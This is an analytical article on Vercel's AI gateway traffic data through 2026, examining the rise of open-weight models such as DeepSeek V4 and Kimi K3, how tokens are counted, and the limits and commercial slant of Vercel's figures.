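# Vercel's Data on the Shift to Open-Weight AI Models

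## Open-weight models, tokens and AI gateways

Vercel, which hosts web applications, also runs an AI gateway, a service that passes requests from software applications to hundreds of AI models and records the traffic. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, processed less than 10% of the gateway's text in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Heise online (2026) put their share above 70% in October. However, these models accounted for only 14% of estimated spending in August.

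### What downloading a model allows

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. Setting these numbers through training is the expensive part. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

The lab that trained an open-weight model publishes that file, and anyone can run the model subject to its licence. A closed model is available only through services that its developer controls or authorises. Anthropic's Claude is closed, so customers send text to a server and get text back without receiving the weights.

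A company that holds the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on its own examples. It can also run the same version for as long as it likes and keep its data on its own machines. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) lists the attractions for businesses as fine-tuning, lower cost and more control, including more assurance that their data will not be used to train a competing product. But that assurance depends on who runs the model, because a company that sends its text to someone else's servers has to trust the operator's data policy, even if the weights are public.

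Many companies will need somebody else's servers because the largest open-weight models are very large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than one processor can hold in its fast memory. Smaller models need less hardware but are less capable. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the drop on the Intelligence Index, a composite test score from the firm Artificial Analysis, is ten points for a model that fits on one server and twenty-three points for one that fits on a single graphics processor. The company whose computers run a model for a given request is called its host. For open-weight models, the host is often a third company rather than the lab or the customer.

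Open-weight is also a weaker condition than open source, although people use the terms interchangeably. Vercel's first report on gateway traffic, *AI Gateway production index*, uses "OSS models" (for open-source software) in the summary and "open-weights families" further down. The standard definition of open source, from the nonprofit Open Source Initiative, requires an AI release to include an account of the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included that account. Some releases are fuller, such as that of a public consortium in Switzerland, which published its model's weights, data and training code. But with the usual open-weight release, an outsider can run and modify the model but can't rebuild it or check what went into it. The Initiative cautioned in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that public availability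 does not necessarily imply "meaningful openness".

### Tokens, and why agents use so many

Models read and write text in tokens, which are also the unit of billing. A token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Labs and hosts usually charge one rate for input, the tokens a model reads, and a higher rate for output, the tokens it writes. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026). At those prices, 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents cost eight cents, and a 1,000-token answer costs another four.

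Cached tokens complicate billing. Successive requests often begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or a document under discussion. A host can store the work it did on that text and reuse it, typically charging a lower rate for these cached tokens. Cloudflare, which runs its own gateway, warns that some providers include cached tokens in the input count while others report them separately, so its software has to adjust to avoid counting them twice. Databricks, which publishes an index of its customers' gateway traffic, values cached tokens at their own rate. The usage records in Vercel's *What is an AI gateway?* have separate fields for input, output, cached input and cache creation, and for reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer.

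An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in steps, using tools to do things like query a database or run code. The model keeps no memory between steps, so each time it has to process the whole conversation again, along with the latest result. Vercel estimates that an agent making ten tool calls uses roughly ten times as many tokens as a chat.

That estimate can be low. Suppose a task starts with 2,000 tokens of context and every tool call adds 1,000. Ten tool calls and a final answer make eleven requests, with inputs that grow from 2,000 tokens to 12,000. The inputs total 77,000 tokens, nearly forty times what a single question would have used. Most of this is repeated text, and much of it may qualify for the cached rate, which would make the bill grow more slowly than the token count.

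In April 2026, 22.2% of requests on Vercel's gateway ended with a tool call, and those requests used 58.9% of all tokens. Six months earlier, the figures were 11.4% and 31.6%. In April, requests that ended with a tool call used about five times as many tokens on average as those that did not. Vercel says they used about 2.6 times as many as "the rest", but that figure compares them with the average for all requests. A model that becomes popular for agents can therefore greatly increase its share of the gateway's tokens with a modest number of requests.

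### One request through the gateway

A gateway lets an application send all its model requests to a single address. Without one, a developer who wants models from four labs may need four accounts, four sets of credentials and slightly different connecting code for each.

Each request names a model with a short string, such as "anthropic/claude-opus-4.8". Vercel's gateway then picks a host that offers the model, based on each host's recent uptime and response speed, unless the customer has set an order of preference. In one example from Vercel's documentation, a request for a Claude model goes first to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models, and goes to Anthropic only if Vertex fails. Anthropic is the lab in both cases. Open-weight models can have many more hosts, since any company with the hardware can offer them if the licence allows it. For example, a request for a DeepSeek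 model can be sent to a host other than DeepSeek.

If the chosen host returns an error, reaches its rate limit or takes too long, the gateway tries another. The customer can also list fallback models, so the response may come from a different model than the one first requested. The application receives only the final result. In April, about 3.5% of requests succeeded after the gateway switched hosts or models. These requests were larger than average, accounting for 5.1% of tokens.

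The gateway also keeps a log. Vercel's *How to build your own AI model router* describes a record of every model and host tried, with the error and response time for each attempt. The gateway adds token counts and cost to this record. Vercel says it does not store the text that passes through the gateway or train on it. Its published statistics come from anonymised totals of the routing data.

Customers can pay for all this through Vercel, or they can bring their own keys. A key is the secret string that identifies an account, so a company that already has a contract with OpenAI can give the gateway its OpenAI key and keep using that account. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway* documentation, this requires changing the settings but not the code. Vercel adds no markup. If a request on the customer's key fails, the gateway by default retries it on Vercel's own credentials and bills the customer's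 Vercel credit. Because customers with their own contracts may well have negotiated discounts, Vercel values all traffic at published list prices in its reports.

### How easy it is to change models

Because the model is a string in the request, replacing a closed model with an open-weight one can be a one-line edit. Vercel says that for its largest customers, switching labs is "closer to a config change than to a vendor migration". In April, these customers, teams that sent more than 10 million requests a month, regularly used an average of 35 models, compared with three for teams that sent between 1,000 and 10,000. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that AI models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, and that most traffic went to models less than two months old.

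For many companies, the edit is the smallest part of switching models. In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reported that some 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none. In 45% of cases, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model.

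Engineers write their prompts, tools and tests around how one model behaves, and another model may behave differently inside the same software. Fine-tuning does not carry over to a new model either. Ren Zhang, who heads AI product at PayPal, said the company decided to do less fine-tuning partly because it has to be repeated for each new model.

These findings conflict with Vercel's less than they appear to. The survey had no question about whether companies used a gateway, and developers who sign up for one presumably care more than most about being able to switch models, so gateway traffic is likely to shift sooner and further than AI use as a whole. Willingness to switch also depends on the kind of work. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, told VentureBeat that he would let a small model finish an open-source coding challenge that a larger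 one had started, but that in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

### Vercel's customers and its two publications

Vercel mainly hosts and delivers web applications. It also maintains Next.js, a widely used toolkit for building them, and sells v0, a tool that generates applications from written descriptions. Vercel first built its AI gateway to keep v0 online across several model providers, then turned it into a product when other teams asked for the same thing.

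The first report on the gateway's traffic, from May 2026, covered seven months of use by more than 200,000 teams. A team can be tiny. Okara, a customer Vercel showcases, has four people, and more than 120,000 businesses use its AI marketing product. In April, consumer applications accounted for 62.6% of the gateway's tokens and business applications for 29.7%, with the rest unclassified. These numbers exclude people who chat with Claude on Anthropic's own website and companies that run open-weight models on their own servers without going through the gateway.

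That May report became a monthly series, the Production Index. Each edition covers data through the previous month, so the July edition, Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), reports on June. The editions combine charts with Vercel's commentary on which labs gained or lost and for what kinds of work. Vercel sells the gateway, and its commentary leans towards concluding that customers should use many models and route between them.

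The second publication is a set of public leaderboards with daily figures. Vercel's *AI Gateway Leaderboards* documentation describes four rankings: models, labs, providers (Vercel's word for hosts) and applications whose owners have agreed to appear. Anyone can download the data, which go back to 1 October 2025. A sample row in Vercel's *Access and share AI Gateway leaderboard data* gives the model Gemini 3 Flash 23.9% of text tokens on 10 May 2026. The leaderboards contain only shares and ranks, not absolute volumes, so a lab's share can fall on a day when its traffic rises. The Production Index partly makes up for this by including growth rates for the gateway as a whole, such as the 29% rise in tokens in June.

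Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* page also shows reach, the percentage of teams that use a given model at all. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, had the highest reach in the three months to mid-November 2026, at 19.0% of teams. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* announced that Jev's first-day share of teams was more than twice that of any other recent launch. Reach counts a hobbyist and a large company equally, while token share gives nearly all the weight to heavy users, so the two rankings can differ a lot.

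### The labs behind the models

Five Chinese labs supply the open-weight models that recur in Vercel's figures:

- DeepSeek, whose V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of all the gateway's tokens in July, more than any other model, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*.
- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, which releases models under its own name.
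- StepFun, which makes the Step models.

The main closed models come from four American companies:

- Anthropic makes Claude, in versions that run from the small Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable.
- OpenAI makes the GPT models.
- Google makes Gemini, whose cheap and fast Flash versions carry most of its gateway traffic.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.

A lab can release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI, for example, has published the weights of some of its smaller models, so *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-weight adoption, lists it among the established leaders, along with DeepSeek. The report lists Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai among the new entrants.

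## Vercel's monthly figures from December 2025 to November 2026

Most of the rise in open-weight use on Vercel's gateway came after April 2026. For each figure, the table gives the month measured and the edition of the Production Index that reported it.

| Month measured | Edition that reported it | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | September 2026 | under 10% |
| April 2026 | July 2026 | 11% |
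| May 2026 | June 2026 | at least 17% |
| June 2026 | July 2026 | 29% |
| July 2026 | August 2026 | 36% |
| August 2026 | September 2026 | 56% |
| September 2026 | October 2026 | over 70% |

The April and June figures come from Vercel's July edition, and the July figure comes from its August edition, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported the 56% for August in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and Vaughan-Nichols gave the December figure alongside the August one. The May entry is a minimum because Vercel put DeepSeek alone at 17% that month, and other open-weight labs also had some traffic. The month in the last row is inferred because heise online reported the figure on 19 October, and an October edition would normally cover September.

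The share rose unevenly, by 18 points in the two months to June, 7 points in July, 20 in August and at least 14 in September. Daily shares sometimes exceeded the monthly averages, reaching a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). These are shares of a total that was also growing fast, by 59% in July alone.

### The gateway in April

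In April, Google had 38% of the tokens in Vercel's data, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 13% and xAI 10%. Open-weight labs had most of the remaining 13%. DeepSeek, which soon became the largest of them, had less than 1%.

The cheaper work moved among Kimi, MiniMax and GLM models, mainly in consumer applications and tools for building software. MiniMax had 10% of the tokens in software building. Vercel saw "no loyalty to specific labs" among customers using these models, which is consistent with them switching between similar products whenever a better or cheaper one comes out.

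Open-weight models had gained little share in back-office work, such as processing a company's records, where Anthropic had 71% of tokens, compared with only 7% in consumer applications. Vercel attributes the difference to customers paying for stronger models where mistakes are expensive. A consumer who gets a poor answer from a personal assistant can usually just ask again, so there is less reason to pay extra.

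### DeepSeek V4 in May

DeepSeek launched V4 Flash and V4 Pro in May, and its share of tokens rose from under 1% to 17% within the month. That put it third, ahead of OpenAI. Vercel attributed almost all of DeepSeek's volume to those two models.

V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost about a sixth of a cent. Vercel estimated that V4 Flash was 20 to 50 times cheaper than comparable Anthropic models. It was also 8 to 12 times cheaper than Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which were already low-priced.

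Vercel argued that price alone could not have moved so much traffic in a month. It said teams ran V4 through their existing tests and found the output good enough to use. Vercel inferred this, since a gateway's logs contain requests and costs but not customers' test results. The main argument for it is that cheap models had long been on the gateway without attracting nearly as much traffic. But V4 Flash was also much cheaper than rivals such as Kimi K2.6, so the launch month's data can't really separate the effects of price and quality.

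Later usage is better evidence. V4 Flash was still gaining traffic in July, when it processed 70% more tokens than the next model. Customers could switch models by editing one line, so they would probably have left by then if it had failed at the work they gave it. This suggests that it was good enough for those jobs, but not that it was as good as the expensive models.

Many of those jobs were in programming. DeepSeek had 49% of the tokens that coding agents used in May, against Anthropic's 28%. Coding agents used about a fifth of all tokens in April. If that proportion held in May, they accounted for around 10 of DeepSeek's 17 percentage points. Agents use so many tokens that a fairly small number of busy teams could produce this jump.

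Vercel reported that roughly one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production by June. Such models already processed 29% of all tokens by then, so their early rise was much narrower among large companies than the token share might suggest.

### GLM 5.2 in June

Z.ai released GLM 5.2 to developers on 16 June. The model was meant for long tasks that an agent carries out over many steps. Z.ai published it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use, and charged about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8.

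GLM 5.2's daily tokens grew about 50-fold by the end of June. It ranked eleventh on the gateway in the final week and as high as seventh on single days. In barely two weeks, it processed 76% of all the tokens that GLM models handled in June. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, previously the fastest in Vercel's charts to overtake the rest of its family, didn't reach a similar share of Gemini tokens until its second month. The number of customers using GLM 5.2 grew much faster than its tokens, so many teams seem to have been trying it on a small scale.

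However, GLM 5.2 contributed little to June's 29%. DeepSeek had 22.6% of tokens that month, which leaves about 6 points for Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together, down from about 10 in April. DeepSeek's growth therefore more than accounts for the increase in the open-weight total between April and June. Fifty-fold growth from a very small base can still be a small amount, and GLM 5.2 was available for only half the month.

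Another event in June, the suspension of Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5, could in principle have led customers to switch to open-weight models, whose weights nobody could withdraw. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and within four days customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then suspended access from 12 June until 1 July after a US export-control directive took effect.

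The figures give this idea little support. Anthropic's share of tokens was 32% in both May and June, so the suspension did not visibly reduce its traffic. Its share fell two points in July, after Fable 5 had come back.

### Kimi K3 in July

On 16 July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was also meant for long agent tasks. Total volume across Kimi models more than quadrupled during the month, and Vercel attributed nearly all of the new traffic to K3. K3's daily volume tripled between its launch week and the last week of July, and it ranked eighth on the gateway on the last full day of the month.

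A typical request to K3 used about twelve times as many tokens as one to its predecessor, K2.5, so a team that switched could have increased its token count twelvefold without making more requests. By the end of July, K3's requests were as large as those to Claude Opus 4.8. The size of its requests is a large part of why K3 reached the top ten when it was two weeks old, so its rank reflects the length of its tasks as well as its popularity.

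Smaller labs supplied most of July's seven-point rise in the open-weight share. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax together went from about 6% of all tokens to about 11%. DeepSeek added two or three points, going from 22.6% to about a quarter. It also passed Google that month to become the second-largest lab by volume, behind Anthropic. Vercel had predicted in the previous edition that an open-weight lab would soon reach second place.

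### The majority in August and the rise to 70%

August brought the biggest known monthly increase, from 36% to 56%. Some of that increase would have happened without new customers. K3 had been available for only half of July, so its August total would have been much higher even if its daily traffic had stayed at the late-July level.

But prices suggest that cheaper models processed a larger share of the tokens. Kitson reported that the average price per token across the gateway fell by 23.2% in August. Open-weight models accounted for 14% of spending and 56% of tokens that month, up from 8.6% and 36% in July. Together, these figures imply that the average open-weight token cost about a fifth less in August than in July.

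Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. If those two had led the growth in August, the average price of an open-weight token would have risen. Very cheap models such as V4 Flash more likely led the growth, unless the labs cut their prices enough to keep the average from rising.

The share then passed 70% for the first time. Heise online reported the figure along with a growing willingness to switch. That describes customers' behaviour more than it explains the increase, but it fits the pattern of the preceding months. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the gateway's tokens in April, so most of its traffic by July came from teams that had recently chosen to use it.

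### Google's loss of share

Google lost more than any other lab between April and July. The last two rows of this table come from subtraction, so they are approximate.

| Share of gateway tokens | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 38% | – | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 32% | 32% | 29.8% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12.5% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek | under 1% | 17% | 22.6% | about 25% |
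| Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax | about 10% | – | about 6% | about 11% |
| All others, including xAI | about 12% | – | about 5% | about 11% |

Over the three months, Google lost 27 points, close to DeepSeek's gain of about 24. However, the monthly figures don't clearly show that Google's customers moved to DeepSeek.

Until June, Google's share fell mostly because other traffic grew. Vercel's growth rates imply that the number of tokens Google processed hardly changed between April and June. Google's models did very little of the kinds of work that were growing. In June they processed less than 2% of coding-agent tokens, compared with 57% of personal-assistant tokens and 54% of education tokens. Consumer applications fell from 62.6% of all tokens in April to 43% in June, while business applications rose from 29.7% to 46%. A lab that mainly served consumers would therefore have lost share even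 if its customers had changed nothing.

April may also have been an unusual month for Google. In the July edition, Vercel wrote of an "April surge" that had since unwound, and Google's share of spending did jump from 8% in March to 21% in April. But in the June edition, Vercel described the labs' shares of volume as changing only slowly from February to April, which is hard to reconcile with the July account. If the surge was real, starting the comparison in April exaggerates Google's longer-term decline. It probably also exaggerates the open-weight rise a little, since extra Google traffic would have lowered every other lab's share that month.

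In July, Google's token count fell too, by about 29%, and this time customers seem to have replaced its models. Vercel found that Google's share of personal-assistant tokens fell by more than half in one month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. V4 Flash alone processed more tokens than all of Google's models combined.

Vercel's first report had described Google's reliance on its Gemini Flash models as a bet whose success depended on how much customers used Flash. Google then launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May at a higher price than the previous version, 3.0. At the end of the month, 3.0 still had 90% of the Flash family's tokens and 3.5 had only 7%. Flash customers evidently cared about price, and DeepSeek had just begun offering them a very cheap alternative.

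Even in July, DeepSeek gained only two or three points of share across the whole gateway, while Google lost 13.3. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax gained about five points between them, and OpenAI gained 2.5. The remaining labs and hosts gained about six, and some of that may have been open-weight models running on other companies' servers, which this count leaves out. Vercel wrote that most of the share Google gave up went to DeepSeek, but that passage was about personal assistants, where the claim may well be true.

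GPT-5-Nano, the least expensive model in the GPT-5 family, accounted for 85% of the volume that OpenAI added in July. Some customers looking for low prices therefore stayed with closed models or moved from one closed model to another.

xAI also lost ground early on. It had 10% of tokens in April, but by June it was part of a remainder of only about 5%, so it must have lost around half of its share or more. Anthropic, by contrast, had a larger share in July than in April. Up to that point, the growth of open-weight models had not come at Anthropic's expense in tokens.

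After July, the loss of share clearly spread beyond Google. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 53% of tokens in July. If open-weight models had over 70% in September, the three companies had less than 30%. Even if Google's share had fallen to zero, the combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to drop from about 43% to under 30%. Their token counts may still have grown, since total use of the gateway was growing.

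### How long models keep their traffic

In November, press attention turned to how quickly customers replace models. The two findings that Cawley reported on 12 November, the six-week half-life and the dominance of models less than two months old, are consistent. If new models arrive at a steady rate and each one's traffic halves every six weeks, half of all traffic goes to models less than six weeks old, about 63% to models less than two months old, and 95% to models less than six months old. Vercel's July figure for the six-month window was lower, with 81% of tokens going to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Either turnover sped up between July and November, or some models keep their traffic much longer than the half-life suggests.

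Some new models quickly replaced their predecessors, while other models stayed in heavy use for longer. Kimi K3 had 82% of its family's tokens by the last week of July, about two weeks after its release, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month. But V4 Flash was the most used model on the gateway two months after its launch, and Gemini 3.0 Flash kept nearly all of its family's traffic in May because its successor cost more. Models also gain traffic for a while before they lose it, so a constant half-life is a rough description at best.

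Fast turnover makes it easier for open-weight models to gain share and to lose their lead, because customers can switch models without waiting for contracts to expire or rebuilding their software. Google went from first place to fourth in three months, and a closed lab that offered a good enough model at DeepSeek's prices could probably win traffic back about as quickly. The total open-weight share is likely to be steadier than any single model's share, because customers who leave one open-weight model often have several others to choose from.

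## How Vercel counts open-weight usage

The monthly shares depend on which models Vercel classes as open-weight. In the July and August editions of the Production Index, Vercel added up the tokens of four labs that run their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. That total leaves out open-weight models from other labs, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and StepFun's Step models.

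The rule also seems to leave out some use of the four labs' own models. Vercel sorts these tokens by host, so a request for a DeepSeek model that goes to another company's servers would not count. If DeepSeek's servers slowed down and the gateway sent requests to other hosts, the open-weight share would fall even though customers were using the same model.

Vercel calls this method conservative, and it mostly is. But it could also overcount open-weight usage, because it classifies tokens by lab rather than by model. If one of the four labs offered a closed model on its own servers, that model's tokens would count as open-weight. Nothing in the two editions suggests that this happened on any scale.

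Vercel used a different rule to find that one in eight enterprise customers used open-weight models in June. It counted customers by the model they used, regardless of who hosted it. A company running Qwen on another firm's servers counts as an adopter, but its tokens are not part of June's 29%. Combining the two figures, for example to estimate tokens per adopter, would therefore be a mistake.

The labs' token shares limit how much open-weight usage the four-lab rule could have missed. In June, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had about 66% of tokens and the four open-weight labs had 29%, which leaves 5% for everyone else. If all of that was open-weight, the open-weight share would have been about 34%. In July everyone else had 11%, so the open-weight share could have been as high as 47% instead of 36%. Any Gemma or GPT-OSS tokens that Vercel counted under Google or OpenAI would raise these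 maximums a little.

A fixed list of labs also goes out of date quickly, because most traffic on the gateway goes to models less than two months old, as Cawley reported. Usage of a new lab's popular open-weight model would not count toward the open-weight share until Vercel added the lab to the list.

### Whether the definition changed in September

The first edition, which covered April, had no open-weight total. Vercel later gave April's share as 11% in the July and August editions and, according to Kitson, as 13% in the September edition.

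Vercel warned in July that it might revise earlier months because data might still be incomplete, and in August that it might do so because the methodology might change. Either reason could explain the new April figure.

In April, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had 87% of the tokens and the four open-weight labs had 11%, which left about 2% for everyone else. Vercel could have reached 13% by widening its definition only if it counted nearly all of that 2% as open-weight. This is possible, especially since the figures are rounded, but late or corrected data would explain the revision just as well.

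Kitson and Vaughan-Nichols do not give the September edition's definition, and neither does *Vercel-Index* (2026), the short heise online notice that announced the 70% figure. It is unclear from these accounts whether Vercel added StepFun, began counting by model or only corrected its data.

A new definition could have produced some of the jump from 36% in July to 56% in August only if Vercel used a wider definition for August without recalculating July's figure. Vaughan-Nichols still gave 36% for July, which is consistent with either an unchanged definition or an old figure carried over.

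Much of the increase would remain even if every token in July's 11% remainder were open-weight. The wider definition would then have put July's share at about 47%, and the share would still have risen nine points in August.

The April revision suggests a much smaller effect. The gateway's volume more than doubled between April and July, so models that accounted for two percentage points in April would have accounted for less than one in July if their own traffic had stayed level, and about two if it had grown as fast as the gateway's. On that basis, a new definition would explain a point or two of the 20.

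Prices also suggest that most of the jump was real. Vercel's average price per token is total spending divided by total tokens, so it doesn't depend on which models count as open-weight. In July, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, so the average closed token cost about six times as much as the average open-weight one. At those prices, a real rise in the open-weight share of tokens from 36% to 56% would have lowered the gateway's average price by about 24%, close to the actual fall of 23.2%.

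A move of only nine points would have lowered the average by roughly 11%, and cheaper closed models would have had to account for the rest of the drop. Kitson reported that nine in ten teams using Claude Fable 5 cut back that month, and that more of them switched to Opus 5, a closed model at about half the price, than to any other model. But Fable 5 made up 13.2% of July's spending, so halving the price of all that work would have lowered the average by less than 7%. The two changes together would still have lowered the average by less than it actually fell.

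The claim that open-weight models processed a majority of August's tokens is fairly safe under either definition. If Vercel still used the four-lab rule, any open-weight models it missed were in the other 44%, and counting them would only increase the majority.

### Single days and whole months

Vaughan-Nichols quoted Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, calling 22 August a "record day", with open-weight models at 62% of tokens. That was six percentage points above the month's average. A record day is higher than usual, and late August would probably have been above the average anyway because the share was rising.

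The record day was also a Saturday. Back-office work relied heavily on Claude in April, and companies presumably do less of it at weekends, so the open-weight share may be higher on those days. Vercel's daily data would show whether it is.

Constellation Research gave another single-day figure, 28.4% on 24 June, which is close to the 29% for that month. But its figure for the two months to 22 August, "about half" of all tokens, is harder to reconcile with the monthly editions. If total traffic grew as fast in August as in July, the monthly shares combine to about 45%. Constellation may have rounded loosely, or the Vercel chart behind its figure may cover more open-weight models than the four-lab count does.

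The leaderboards show the most recent day's share beside each model by default, so people can easily mistake a daily figure for a longer-term one. Averaging the daily shares doesn't give the monthly figure. If open-weight models process 40% of the gateway's 1 trillion tokens one day and 60% of its 3 trillion the next, the simple average is 50%, but they processed 2.2 trillion of the 4 trillion tokens, or 55%.

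Because Vercel publishes daily shares without volumes, outsiders can't weight the days by traffic. In a month when both total traffic and the open-weight share are rising, a simple average of the daily shares will be lower than the true monthly share.

### How tokens differ as a measure of work

A model's share of tokens can change even if it does the same amount of work. One reason is that labs use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one model's tokeniser splits a document into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,200, a customer who switches from the first model to the second will use 20% more tokens to read the same document.

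Models also differ in how many tokens they use to answer the same question. One may answer in a sentence, while another first writes several pages of reasoning, which also count as tokens. Kimi K3's twelvefold increase in tokens per request presumably comes partly from longer and harder tasks, but the token count does not show how much comes from the model writing more for the same task.

Jev is at the other extreme. Kitson described it as producing structured answers that software can use directly, with no free text. A model that reads a customer's message and returns only a category may be valuable while generating very few tokens.

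Repeated input probably makes a larger difference. In its August edition, Vercel counted "all tokens routed" through the gateway and mentioned no reduction for cached tokens, so these may well count in full. In the earlier example of an agent that makes ten tool calls, counting only new text would cut the input from 77,000 tokens to 12,000.

Counting repeated text in full affects the open-weight share when open-weight models do more agent work than closed ones. It probably raised DeepSeek's share in May, when DeepSeek's share of coding-agent tokens was nearly three times its share of all tokens, while Anthropic's was slightly below its overall share.

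Cloudflare found that hosts also differ in how they report cached tokens. If Vercel did not correct for this, its token count for the same task would depend on which host handled the request.

### How one application can move the total

A single very busy customer can noticeably change the gateway's figures. Suppose the gateway processes 100 trillion tokens in a month, 36 trillion of them on open-weight models. One application uses 5 trillion of the total, all on a closed model. Its owner then switches it to an open-weight model, and no other customer's usage changes.

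| Hypothetical month | Open-weight tokens | Closed tokens | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 36 trillion | 64 trillion | 36% |
| After the switch, same token use | 41 trillion | 59 trillion | 41% |
| After the switch, three times the token use | 51 trillion | 59 trillion | 46% |

The share rises by five points if the new model uses the same number of tokens, and by ten points if it uses three times as many because it writes longer answers and reasoning. In both cases, only one of more than 200,000 teams has changed anything, and its application may be doing the same job as before.

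Vercel's public figures don't show how close this is to reality, since its voluntary ranking of applications gives no volumes.

There is some evidence that the changes in July went well beyond one application. Vercel reports that among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix. But 10 million tokens is less than a millionth of the gateway's monthly traffic, so thousands of teams of that size could change models with little effect on the total, and a few very large teams could determine most of it.

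The share of teams using each model, which Vercel calls reach, also suggests that heavy users have a lot of influence. Over the three months to mid-November, no model from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax or StepFun was in the top ten by reach on Vercel's leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tenth, with 7.0% of teams, so no model from those labs was used by more than about 7% of teams.

Vercel also ranks models by how many teams use them as their primary model, the one that processes most of a team's tokens. None of the five labs had a model in the top nine, and the ninth was primary for only 2.5% of teams, so each of the labs' models was primary for at most that share. Their combined share could be much larger, because teams may be spread across many open-weight models. Still, it is striking that open-weight models could process more than 70% of tokens when so few teams used any one of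 them as their primary model.

### Traffic outside the gateway

Vercel's customers differ from AI users as a whole. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes the typical customer as an application team that already works on Vercel's platform and wants one key and one bill. According to Sacra, large companies are more likely to choose a product such as Kong if they want a gateway inside their own systems and control over which employees can use which models. Vercel's data probably under-represents these companies, which may well choose different models.

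Vercel's data leaves out much of the use of closed models, because customers can connect directly to the lab instead of going through a gateway. Tunguz's *model release exhaustion* makes this point about OpenRouter, another gateway, whose rankings leave out requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Vercel's data also excludes subscriptions such as ChatGPT, which people use through the lab's own website or app. Both gaps make open-weight models' share of all AI use look larger than it is.

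Other gaps work in the opposite direction. The data leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware or buy directly from specialist hosts. Constellation Research reported that Fireworks, one such host, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Vercel's whole gateway handles tens of trillions a month, so nearly all of Fireworks's traffic must come from elsewhere. More than 95% of Fireworks's traffic goes to models that customers have specialised with their own data, which a customer choosing standard models through a gateway would not need.

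The large cloud platforms are harder to classify because they sell both open-weight and closed models. Lambert (2026) wrote in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure probably have a large share of the market for running open models, but that he had not seen either company break down its usage by type of model. He called the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

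These gaps can't be added up to get a corrected market share because the missing volumes are mostly unknown. Constellation Research also warned against treating Vercel's figures as overall market share. The trend is somewhat more reliable than the level, because a gap that stays the same size can't produce a rise. But the gateway was growing so fast that its mix of customers may have been changing.

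### Vercel's interest and its open data

Vercel benefits when customers use many models, because a company that needs only one lab has less reason to use a gateway. The advice Vercel gives alongside its data reflects this interest. Its first report in the series ended by telling developers to plan for several models from different providers and design their applications around routing. In the July edition, Vercel noted that different labs led in text, images and video, and concluded that using the leading model in each would require at least three labs. That is true, but many customers don't need models for all three, or don't need the leading ones.

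Rauch's announcement of the record day had a similar slant. He called the rise "very likely just the start" and argued that developers' tools should work with any model, which would also make them easier to use with Vercel's gateway. The charts people share from the leaderboards carry AI Gateway branding, according to Vercel, so the figures also serve as advertising.

However, it isn't clear that Vercel gains from open-weight models in particular. It adds no markup to token prices, and a customer switching between several closed labs needs a gateway just as much. Vercel also published figures that weaken the case for an open-weight takeover, including figures showing that Anthropic received most of the spending in every month it had measured. Its four-lab rule probably gave a lower open-weight share than counting every open-weight model would have. Vercel's commercial interest seems more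 likely to affect which findings it promotes and what advice it draws from them than the counts themselves.

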